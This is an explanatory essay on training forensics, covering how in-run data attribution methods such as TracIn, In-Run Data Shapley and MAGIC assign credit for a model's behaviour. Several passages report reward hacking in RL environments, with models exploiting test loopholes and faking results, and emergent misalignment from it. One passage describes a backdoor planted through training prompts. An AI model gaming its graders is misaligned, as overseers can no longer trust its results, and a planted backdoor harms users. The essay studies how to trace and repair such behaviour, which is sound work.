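# Credit within a single training run as a notion of cause for training forensics

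## Training runs and the three purposes of an investigation

Training forensics is the search for the parts of an AI model's training that caused it to behave badly. The candidates are usually pieces of training data or, where the model learned by attempting tasks, the environments that set and scored those tasks. The behaviour may be serious, or as trivial as a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to one reward signal. Most of the tools come from data attribution, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines as measuring the influence of each training entity on a model's behaviour. An entity can be a single token (a word or a piece of one), a document, a group of documents or a whole domain of text.

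Some attribution methods go through a single training run step by step and add up each example's effects on the model. The sum is the example's run-conditioned credit, or in-run credit. It describes only the run that took place, so it doesn't establish what would have happened without the example. Whether in-run credit counts as a cause, and how an investigator may use it, depends partly on how training works and partly on the purpose of the investigation.

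### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training changes only the parameters. The training program calculates which way to change them using the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a given example. For a model that is learning to continue text, the loss on a passage is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next.

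The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss on that example. The learning rate sets how far they move. In practice the program takes a whole batch of examples at once, adds up their gradients and changes the parameters a single time, and that change is one update, or step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, write it as

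$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters before step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at some moment, and a complete run is a sequence of checkpoints from $w_0$, before any training, to the final model $w_T$. Developers usually save only a few of them, since each one is as large as the model itself.

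A toy model illustrates one feature of this rule. It has a single parameter $w$, which is also its only output, and its loss is the squared distance between $w$ and a target. The parameter starts at 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has the target 5, so its gradient is −6 and it raises $w$ by 0.6. Example B has the target 1, so its gradient is 2 and it lowers $w$ by 0.2. If both are in one batch, $w$ ends at 2.4. If A comes first and B second, in separate steps, $w$ goes to 2.6 and then to 2.28. If B comes first, $w$ goes to 1.8 and then to 2.44.

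So the same two examples, used once each, can produce three different models. A's own push also changed, from 0.6 when it came first to 0.64 when it came second, because it acted on different parameters. Because an example's effect depends on the step at which it is used and the parameters at that step, we use the word "occurrence" for one use of one example at one step of a run.

Training programs usually choose the order of the data and the starting parameters at random, and some also switch off random parts of the model during each step. A random seed, which is a number the developer gives the program's random number generator, determines all these choices. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds follow the same recipe but produce different models, and it takes experiments to find out how much the models differ.

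### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning the model produces the training examples, whereas in the toy case they existed before training began. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual arrangement in early 2026. An environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated website. A task is a prompt that sets an objective, plus a grader that scores how far the model met it. In one common kind of task, the model gets a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the bug is gone. People in the industry use the words "environment" and "task" loosely, so a complaint about an environment may concern only one task.

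Each attempt by the model is a rollout, and its score is the reward. The training program then updates the parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, gives the numbers for one such run. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked math answers against the known result and ran coding answers against test cases. The training process then weighted each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group about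 which approach works.

The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. Each step used 32 questions and 512 rollouts, so the run used about 5.3 million rollouts, each with at most a slight effect on the parameters. The run went through its questions 1.6 times, so each question came up once or twice, but every rollout was new. The model generated rollouts in blocks of 8,192, and the program divided each block into 16 batches, so the last batch in a block came from a version of the model 15 updates old. Because the model samples its answers at random, chance affects the content of the training data as well as their order. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested attribution methods in this setting, so an investigator has little basis for identifying which rollouts caused a habit.

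### How an environment can teach the wrong thing

A grader measures a stand-in for what the developer wants. A model can pass tests by fixing the bug, but it may also find another way to pass them. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed ranked robustness against it first among their quality criteria. One interviewee gave the example of a model that looks up later versions of the repository, where programmers have already fixed the bug.

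This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 15 honest attempts at a hard task fail, while the sixteenth happens to find the shortcut and gets full marks. Under DeepSeek's rule, the lone success gets a weight of nearly 4, more than twice what each of four successes would get. The cheat is the only attempt in the group that the update can reinforce, so the model will try the shortcut slightly more often on similar tasks. Suppliers of environments aim for tasks that models can only just solve (several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts), and on such tasks few honest solutions compete with a rare cheat for reinforcement.

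A model that learns to exploit loopholes in one task can also behave worse on unrelated ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but in most configurations the models learned to use them anyway. Some of these models then behaved worse on tests unrelated to the programming problems, though the effect varied across models and tests.

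An outsider can also plant a behaviour on purpose. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack that hides an unwanted behaviour in a model by tampering only with the training prompts, in a setting where automatic checkers give the reward. In this setting, the model learns a planted behaviour the same way it learns an accidental one. A rollout with the unwanted behaviour scores well, and an update makes that behaviour more likely.

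### This model's habit, or habits of this kind

Philosophers distinguish claims like "this environment caused this model's habit" from claims like "environments like this cause such habits." The first is a singular causal claim, about one event and its effect, like the claim that the drought caused the famine. The second is a general causal claim, like the claim that drowsy driving causes crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) calls these token and type causation, and gives cases in which one holds without the other. Someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not in general cause stained carpets. Similarly, a golfer's ball may hit a tree and bounce into the hole, though hitting a tree is not generally a good way to get it there. In the other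 direction, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although no one has ever drunk one.

All of this also applies to training. In one run, the model may have first discovered a cheat in an environment with little wrong with it, through an accident of sampling that would almost never recur. Conversely, a developer may know from experiments that a certain loophole teaches cheating, even though none of its deployed models learned to cheat from it.

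The experiments at the UK AI Security Institute show how the two questions come apart in practice. In another version, Golechha and colleagues first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, and then ran the reinforcement learning twice, with two random seeds. On a test called Frame Colleague, one run of the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo showed misaligned behaviour 65% of the time and the other 39%. Both runs had the same loopholes, so the loopholes alone cannot explain why the first model reached 65 where the second reached 39. Something in the particulars of each run must. (Part of the gap may also come from the choice of checkpoint, since the researchers mostly picked by hand one from just after cheating peaked.)

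They also ran an ablation, which means retraining with the suspected source removed to see whether the behaviour still appears. In this case, they repeated the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes disabled. For the larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, the loopholes made a significant difference to the overall rate of misaligned behaviour. The smaller model's first run was among the most misaligned of all, but the evidence that loopholes raised its overall rate was weaker, because the version trained without them had also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

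Wang and colleagues make a related objection to attribution by retraining. Methods that retrain a model many times on different subsets of the data measure an example's average contribution to the models that a recipe produces. That average can differ a good deal from the example's contribution to one specific model, especially when the outcome is sensitive to the starting parameters and the order of the data. They argue that in most real situations, people care about the specific model that someone has trained and deployed. This seems right for an investigator with one misbehaving model, but less clearly right for a developer deciding whether to buy more environments of the same sort for future runs.

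Philosophers disagree about whether singular or general causal claims are more basic. Hume and Mill held that a singular causal claim is true because some general regularity covers the case. Others think general claims summarize singular ones, and Ellery Eells held that neither kind rests on the other. An investigator who agrees with Hume will want to know what regularity underlies a finding about one run, and could look for it in repeated runs or in the update rule, which is a general law about how a gradient changes parameters.

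### What the investigation is for

Suppose a company finds its coding model faking test results and suspects an environment with a loophole, which it bought from an outside supplier. Such purchases are common. Barber and Denain report contracts of six or seven figures per quarter, and suppliers sell some environments to several laboratories at once. The company may want three things from an investigation.

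The purpose of an investigation may be to explain how a particular model acquired a habit. This requires finding out which rollouts were rewarded for it, when in the run that happened, and what the model was already inclined to do by then. The result is a history of one run, which can be good even if nobody can act on it.

The company may want to assign responsibility. The supplier left the loophole in, but someone at the company approved the purchase, and someone else may have set the reward so that passing tests outweighed everything else. To blame any of them, or to seek compensation from the supplier, the company needs to connect what that party did to the harm. It also needs facts that aren't in any record of parameters, such as who knew about the loophole and whose job it was to check.

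The company may instead want to choose a repair. It could close the loophole and retrain, drop the environment, or train the existing model further to try to remove the habit. Before making the repair, it has to predict which option would get rid of the behaviour at a tolerable cost. An accurate history of the old run is useful here only to the extent that it helps with that prediction.

For any of these purposes, the investigator first has to turn "the habit" into a target measure, the number whose change they want to attribute, such as the loss on a test example or the share of coding tasks on which the model fakes a result. Run-conditioned credit is the part of that change attributed to a training example by summing the example's effect on each update that occurred, with the model's states held as they were. A counterfactual is the value the number would have had if the training had been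 different, for instance if the example had been left out.

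## How credit is computed along one training run

To add up an example's effects on every update, an investigator first needs a way to measure its effect on one. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simple method called TracIn. Later methods have refined it, but its central formula is still in use.

### TracIn

Suppose the program trains on one example at a time. At step $t$ it uses example $z$, and the parameters move from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. Let $z'$ be the target, such as a transcript of the model misbehaving. Only $z$ went into the update, so the whole change in the loss on $z'$ goes to $z$. Its score is the sum of these changes over every step that used it:

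$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[ \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \right]$$

The scores of all the examples add up to the loss on the target before training minus the loss after it, because each step starts at the loss where the previous step ended, so the intermediate values cancel. A positive score means that the example $z$ lowered the loss on the target. If the target is a transcript of bad behaviour, the examples with high positive scores are the suspected causes, because they made the transcript more probable.

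In practice developers train on batches, and Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the change in loss from one update among the members of the batch. They settled for an approximation. When the parameters move only a little, the loss on the target changes by roughly

$$\ell(w_{t+1}, z') - \ell(w_t, z') \approx \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The update rule gives the movement $w_{t+1} - w_t$ as a sum of the batch's gradients, times minus the learning rate. Substituting that sum splits the fall in the loss into one term for each member of the batch. The term for $z$ is

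$$\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

and the first-order form of TracIn adds up this term over every step whose batch contained $z$. (If the program averages the gradients in a batch instead of adding them, the formula also divides by the batch size.) The dot product is positive when the parameter changes that help with $z$ also tend to help with $z'$. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

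This formula needs the parameters at every step, but developers save only a few checkpoints. The practical version, TracInCP, computes the same dot product at each saved checkpoint, weights it by the learning rate and adds up the results. It does this for every training example, assuming each is used exactly once between checkpoints.

Computing the score from checkpoints changes what it means. Garima and colleagues note that a TracInCP score can also be read as the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Even an example that was never in the training data can be scored this way, so a high score alone is not evidence that the example affected this run. They also consider it an improvement, in a sense, that the checkpoint form ignores the order of the data, since the order would differ in another run. But an investigator with one misbehaving model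 is studying a particular run, and the order of the data is part of that run.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. Garima and colleagues trained an image classifier on some deliberately wrong labels and used TracInCP to look for them. It found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned different classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

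### From fair division to a single update

In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang and colleagues, reaches almost the same formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. The rule requires a utility function $U(S)$, which gives what any group $S$ of players would earn on its own. Player $z$'s marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when $z$ joins. With $N$ players in a set $D$, and $|S|$ standing for the number of players in a group, the Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

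$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \left[ U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \right]$$

The same number comes out if the players arrive one at a time in random order, each receives whatever their arrival adds, and we average over all possible orders. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
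- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group receive the same.
- Linearity: if one utility function is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of their values under those two.
- Efficiency: the players' values add up to what the whole group earns.

Retraining-based Data Shapley applies this rule to whole training runs. The players are the training examples, and $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained from scratch on the subset $S$. The number of subsets doubles with every added example, and each subset requires its own run. Researchers therefore sample subsets, but even this takes far too much compute for a large model.

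Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by playing a separate small game at every step. The players are the members of the batch, and the utility of a subset is how far the loss on the target would have fallen if only that subset had gone into the update:

$$u_t(S) = \ell(w_t, z') - \ell\Big(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(w_t, z),\; z'\Big)$$

Here a positive number means the loss fell, as in TracIn; the original definition has the opposite sign. An example outside the batch is a null player at that step and gets zero. The utility for the whole run is the sum of $u_t$ over all steps, so by linearity an example's value for the run is the sum of its values at each step.

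Even one step is expensive to calculate exactly, because a batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets. The approximation used for TracIn removes the problem. If each example's effect on the loss simply adds to the others', then $z$ contributes the same amount to every group it joins, and its Shapley value is that amount:

$$\phi_z(u_t) \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Summing this over steps gives the first-order form of TracIn. Wang and colleagues call it "TracIN-Ideal", which can be confusing because the ideal form in the 2020 TracIn paper was the exact difference in loss from training on one example at a time.

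A second-order version allows for curvature, meaning that the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. The Hessian $H_t$ is a table of these rates of change for the loss on the target. Once curvature counts, two examples in a batch have a joint effect on top of their separate ones, and the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally between the pair:

$$\phi_z(u_t) \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z)^{\top} H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z_j)$$

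If two examples push the model the same way and the loss curves upwards in that direction, together they lower the loss by less than the sum of what each would achieve alone, and both lose some credit. Wang and colleagues conclude that an example's credit falls when the training set contains many similar copies of it. However, the sum in the formula covers only the current batch. A copy in another batch affects the example's credit only through $w_t$, for instance because the model has already learned most of what it can from the passage.

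### Accuracy, cost and a test with paraphrases

Wang and colleagues tested the approximations on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, with text from the Pile, a large public collection. They drew random subsets of a batch and compared the approximate $u_t(S)$ with the true value. After they discarded outliers, which mostly arise when the true change is close to zero, the first-order version was generally off by less than 10% and the second-order version by less than 4%. The published version of the paper reports correlations instead of these errors, and in those results the interaction term did not notably improve accuracy. At a typical learning rate of 0.0006, the scores ranked examples almost exactly as a much slower estimate of the Shapley value did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. At 0.005, which is unusually high for this kind of training, the correlation fell to 0.79.

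These comparisons all concern single updates, so they don't show how much the errors cancel or build up over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a full run.

The method is fast because it never writes out each example's gradient separately. For a typical layer, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists: the layer's inputs, and the rates at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs. The dot product of two such gradients equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the output rates, and ordinary training computes all four lists anyway. On one graphics processor, normal training processed 76.2 examples per second, compared with 70.5 with first-order scores and 34.4 with second-order scores. Computing first-order scores one gradient at a time reduced the rate to 4.2.

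Wang and colleagues then asked whether a training passage gets credit for text that doesn't copy it. As targets, they used texts that GPT-4 wrote to be increasingly different from each training passage. For a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, the most different text was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The table gives the average rank of the source passage among about 320,000 training texts. Influence functions are an older method that estimates the effect of removing an example, and BM25 is a search formula that compares only the words.

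| Target text | In-run, first order | In-run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic only | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

So the scores reflect more than shared wording. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that some copyright holders should receive royalties even for outputs that don't resemble their work. The study gives limited support for that, since it averages over only three source passages and a rank doesn't measure the size of a contribution. It also didn't test whether GPT-2 would have been any worse at the violinist story without the Wikipedia passage.

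### What the calculation holds fixed

At each step, the calculation holds fixed the model's actual parameters, the batch, the learning rate, and random choices such as which parts of the model dropout switched off. It varies only which examples from the batch go into that update and measures the loss on the target right after it. The next step starts from $w_{t+1}$, the state that the full batch produced.

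Each step therefore does contain a small counterfactual, about what this update would have done with part of the batch missing. But the consequences of the missing part never reach the following step. This is hard to square with the way Wang and colleagues describe the summed utility of a subset $S$. They interpret it as the loss change over the entire run in a "counterfactual scenario" where training used only $S$. An actual run on $S$ would go through its own sequence of states, starting from $v_0 = w_0$ and continuing with

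$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S \cap B_t} \nabla \ell(v_t, z)$$

The summed utility instead evaluates every gradient at $w_t$, a state that the excluded data helped to produce. The two calculations agree on the first step and usually differ after that. If $S$ is the whole training set, the sum is the actual loss reduction, and if $S$ is empty, it is zero. For subsets in between, the sum generally isn't the loss reduction from any possible run. In the toy model, with A first and B second, B lowers $w$ by 0.32 in this calculation, because B's step was computed at $w = 2.6$. A run on B alone would have started from 2 and lowered $w$ by 0.2.

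In an appendix to the published paper, Wang and colleagues note that the outcome of a particular run depends on the sequence of examples as well as on which examples are in the set, and that extending Shapley's axioms to sequences isn't straightforward. The axioms hold for the game the paper defines, but they don't turn its utilities into predictions about training on less data. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) separates TracIn from earlier methods on similar grounds, because those methods all define influence through changes to the training set.

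Restarting from the real state also leaves out any effect an example has through later steps. Suppose some early documents teach a model to read code, and later examples teach it to cheat on coding tasks. The later examples get full credit for their effect on a model that could already read code, while the early documents get no credit for making that effect possible. The run-fixed removal effect, which repeats the rest of the run without the occurrence, would include this indirect effect.

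### The authors' case for in-run credit

Wang and colleagues prefer in-run credit mainly because it focuses on the deployed model. They add that retraining-based values are unstable, because random seeds can change the estimates a good deal. The noise may even give different values to two examples that deserve the same one. In-run scores don't have this problem because the random choices are part of the record, so anyone who repeats the calculation on the same run gets the same numbers.

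This stability is an advantage, but it applies only to the credit scores from one run. Another run of the same recipe would produce its own scores, and the investigator can't learn how similar they would be by recomputing the first set.

In-run scores also add up to the total change in the loss, though only approximately when computed with the approximate formulas, so each score is a share of a change that happened. The Shapley axioms determine how to divide one step's change among the members of a batch, but they give no reason to divide that change rather than, say, the difference between models trained with and without the data. Shapley's theorem therefore shows that in-run credit is a fair division of each step's change, but it can't show that this is the right notion of contribution.

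There are two further arguments against retraining itself. First, developers usually tune the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data, so anyone who retrains on a small subset must decide whether to tune them again, and that decision can change the resulting values considerably. Second, Garima and colleagues object that if the data contain near copies of an example, deleting one of them is likely to have no effect, even though the copies together matter. TracIn can give each copy credit for the updates it was used in.

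Wang and colleagues still consider retraining the better choice for judging how useful data are to a training recipe in general. Retraining also works for learning methods that don't proceed in steps.

### Target, batch and optimizer

The formulas need the target's gradient at every step, so the developer has to choose the target before training begins. In forensics, however, the behaviour is usually discovered after training. An investigator can then either repeat the whole run exactly, which takes about as much compute as the original training, or use saved checkpoints instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can strongly affect the results and that they don't know which ones are best to use. The target also has to be something with a gradient, such as the loss on a text. The rate at which a model fakes test results has no gradient that the investigator can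 compute directly, but the loss on a set of transcripts could serve as a stand-in. By linearity, the credit for the set is the sum of the credits for its members.

Credit also depends on when the model trains on an example and what else is in the batch. Wang and colleagues tracked the scores of different kinds of data for a mathematical target text over the first 10,000 steps. General web pages helped at the start, but their scores soon turned negative and then drifted towards zero. Scientific papers received by far the largest share of the credit. The average size of the scores also shrank as training went on, so a low score may only mean that the model trained on the example late, when there was less left to learn.

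The remaining dependence is on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The formulas so far assume the plain rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most developers use Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares, and updates the parameters by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_1)\, g_t$$

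where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a variant called AdamW and set $\beta_1$ to 0.9, so the current batch supplied only a tenth of each new average. They nevertheless scored the data with the SGD formula, as a practical substitute. Strictly speaking, their scores describe updates that the run never made, and the error rates of under 10% and 4% also refer to such updates.

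Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived scores for Adam itself. They treat the running averages from earlier steps as fixed, just as the original method treats the parameters. With the same sign convention as above, an example's score at one step is roughly

$$\phi_z \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \left( \frac{c_1 m_{t-1}}{A_t} + \frac{c_2 \nabla \ell(w_t, z)}{A_t} \right)$$

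where $A_t$ comes from the earlier squared gradients and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend only on $\beta_1$ and the step number. The second term is the familiar dot product, rescaled for each parameter. The first contains only momentum from earlier batches, so it is the same for every example in the current batch, and even an example with a gradient of zero would receive it. For an investigator this is an odd result. The momentum came from earlier examples, but the formula gives the credit for it to whichever examples are in the batch when it takes effect.

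The correction makes the scores more accurate. Within a single Adam run, Ding and colleagues compared each score with the measured effect of a one-step Adam update. The Adam scores had a correlation above 0.99 with these effects, against 0.84 for the SGD scores. Their abstract gives 0.11 for SGD scores, but that figure appears to come from comparing separate runs with different optimizers. They also estimated retraining-based values under each optimizer and found almost no correlation between the two sets (0.06). They take this as proof that an example's value depends on the optimizer, but noise in retraining-based values may explain some of the disagreement. A faster version of the Adam method kept about 95% of normal training speed, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full formula, though only 0.75 in the first ten steps of training.

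Ding and colleagues also ran their own paraphrase study, with a smaller model and about 1,000 training texts. When the target was a partial copy of the source, the source's average rank was 3.4 by the Adam scores and 166.4 by the SGD scores. When the texts shared only a topic, the average ranks were 69.4 and 233. The optimizer alone can't explain why the SGD formula did so badly on partial copies, because Wang and colleagues had also trained with a form of Adam, and in their study the same formula ranked the source first among 320,000 texts. The two studies differed in the model, the data and the amount of training, any of which could be responsible.

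## Removal effects within one run and across many runs

In-run credit measures an example's effect only up to the end of the update that used it. An investigator can also ask how the final model would have differed if training had skipped that example and the rest of the run had gone ahead as before. This counterfactual question still concerns one particular run, so someone who cares only about the deployed model can ask it too and isn't limited to in-run credit.

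### One run, repeated without one example

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) defined this kind of counterfactual in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find harmful training examples. Their counterfactual run starts from the same parameters as the real run and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves out one example throughout. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) narrowed the definition to one step, so that the example is missing from a single batch but stays in any others that contained it. They call the resulting change in loss trajectory-specific leave-one-out. A plainer name is the run-fixed removal effect of an occurrence.

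If step $s$ used example $z$, and $w'_t$ stands for the states of the run without it, the effect on the target $z'$ is

$$R_s(z, z') = \ell(w'_T, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

As with credit, a positive number means that the occurrence lowered the loss on the target.

The toy model with one parameter shows how a removal effect differs from credit. With A first and B second, $w$ went from 2 to 2.6 and then to 2.28. Without A, B takes $w$ from 2 to 1.8. So A raised the final $w$ by 0.48, although its credit is 0.6. The removal effect is smaller because A moved $w$ further from B's target, so B's step was larger and undid a fifth of the increase from A. B's removal effect is −0.32, the same as its credit, because B was the last step. The two credits add up to 0.28, the distance $w$ moved over the run. The two removal effects add up to 0.16, so they can't be shares of that movement.

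### Carrying the gradient forward

Measuring these effects exactly takes a new run for every occurrence, so Hara and colleagues derived an approximation. Write $d_t = w'_t - w_t$ for the gap between the two runs. Right after the step that skipped $z$, the gap is just the missing push:

$$d_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(w_s, z)$$

From then on both runs use the same batches, and they differ only because they compute the gradients at different parameters. When the gap is small, the batch's gradient differs between the runs by roughly $K_t d_t$, where $K_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's training loss. Each later step therefore changes the gap to

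$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t K_t)\, d_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Applying this at every remaining step, and then multiplying by the target's gradient at the end of the run, gives

$$R_s(z, z') \approx \eta_s \, \nabla \ell(w_T, z')^{\top} \Big[ (I - \eta_{T-1} K_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} K_{s+1}) \Big] \nabla \ell(w_s, z)$$

In-run credit for the same occurrence is $\eta_s \nabla \ell(w_s, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_s, z)$. The removal effect uses the target's gradient at the final model instead of at step $s$. It also includes the product in square brackets, which describes how later training changed the shift in the parameters caused by the example.

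In the toy model the curvature is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each later step multiplies the push by 0.8, and ten steps would leave 11% of it. Later training can also amplify a push. If the loss curves downwards, as it does at the top of a hill between two valleys, a small push can determine which valley the model ends up in. With a curvature of −2, each step multiplies the push by 1.2, so after ten steps it is about six times as large.

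A real model has many parameters, and the Hessian also describes how changing one parameter alters the gradient for another. The removal effect can therefore include indirect effects, such as the effect of early documents that taught a model to read code.

The approximation gets worse as the two runs become more different. Hara and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples, carried out all 200 removals and compared the estimated and actual rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has only one minimum, tau was at least 0.93. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on income data and 0.45 on newsgroup posts and on handwritten digits. Their error bound for neural networks also grows very quickly with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps if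 the learning rate is small enough and shrinks at a certain pace.

### Data value embedding and the timing of influence

The formula needs a Hessian for every step, which takes far too much compute for a language model. Wang and colleagues replace the Hessian with a matrix built from the gradients of the examples in the batch. They then work backwards from the last step to compute each occurrence's data value embedding, which is everything in the formula except the target's gradient. The embedding's dot product with any target's gradient estimates the removal effect, so an investigator can choose the target after training if the developer stored the gradients during the run.

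With this replacement, an example's embedding is its own gradient minus a correction for every later example, and the correction is larger when the two gradients are more similar. If a model reads one early document on quantum computing and many more later, the first document's removal effect shrinks, because the later ones would have taught the model the same things. However, the new matrix never has negative curvature, so at ordinary learning rates it can shrink the gap between the two runs but can't enlarge it, and the approximation can't represent the hilltop case.

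Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on 1% of the Pile. They compressed the gradients to keep storage manageable, and the embeddings still took 171 gigabytes. For each batch they calculated the average influence on the final model's loss on held-out text, divided by the learning rate. It went through three phases:

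- a very short warm-up at the start, in which influence was exceptionally high;
- a long basin through the early and middle part of training, in which it was low;
- a gradual ascent, in which later data had more and more influence.

The proposed explanation for the warm-up phase is that gradients are large at first and fall quickly, so later data never fully cancel the early updates. In the basin, gradients are already small, and plenty of training remains to overwrite each example's effect. Examples near the end have less training after them to overwrite their effects. In an experiment that supports this explanation, selecting better training batches only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout.

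By contrast, the average in-run credit in the GPT-2 experiment shrank as training went on. The two findings are compatible, since a mid-run example may have changed the model a lot at the time and then lost most of its effect. But an investigator who ranks examples by credit may look too early in the run for data that still affect the final model.

The embeddings have been compared with real removals only on a small network for handwritten digits, where the rank correlation was high. Like the original In-Run Data Shapley scores, they rely on the plain SGD formula.

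### MAGIC and the single-model setting

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid most of these approximations. They start from a problem with predicting the effects of removals when training is random. Let $f$ be the target measure after training on some altered dataset, and $\hat f$ a prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

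A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom's single-model setting keeps the starting parameters, data order and all other random choices fixed. The second term is then zero, so a method could in principle predict exactly how this model would have turned out on different data.

MAGIC gives every training example a weight, which is 1 in the real run and 0 if the example is absent. The target measure is then a function of these weights, and its gradient with respect to them is called the metagradient. The metagradient gives the rate at which the measure changes when an example's weight changes slightly from 1. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing the example by assuming that this rate stays constant as the weight falls to 0. For a group of examples, it adds up the individual predictions.

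The calculation goes backwards through the run, starting with the target's gradient at the final model. At each step it loads the model's state and the batch, works out how the weights affected the target through that update, and converts the gradient into one for the state before the update. The state includes Adam's running averages, so the method handles Adam directly. It effectively multiplies by the same product as before, but with the true curvature.

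Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions with the linear datamodeling score, a common test of attribution methods. They drew many random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each one, and measured the loss on a target. The score is the rank correlation between these losses and the predicted ones, averaged over targets. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. An older method scored 0.25 on the image classifier, and on Gemma the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell when the removals reached 20%, because the rates no longer stay constant over such large changes.

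These results are impressive, but a random 1% of the data isn't much like a suspect environment. An environment's tasks resemble each other, so removing all of them may change the run more than removing the same number of unrelated examples. The linear datamodeling score gives no direct evidence about the effect of removing a whole environment.

MAGIC also requires a "smooth" training process, in which a slight change to the weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Many standard training setups don't meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves those steps out of the attribution, and some of Pythia's most influential data came right at the start.

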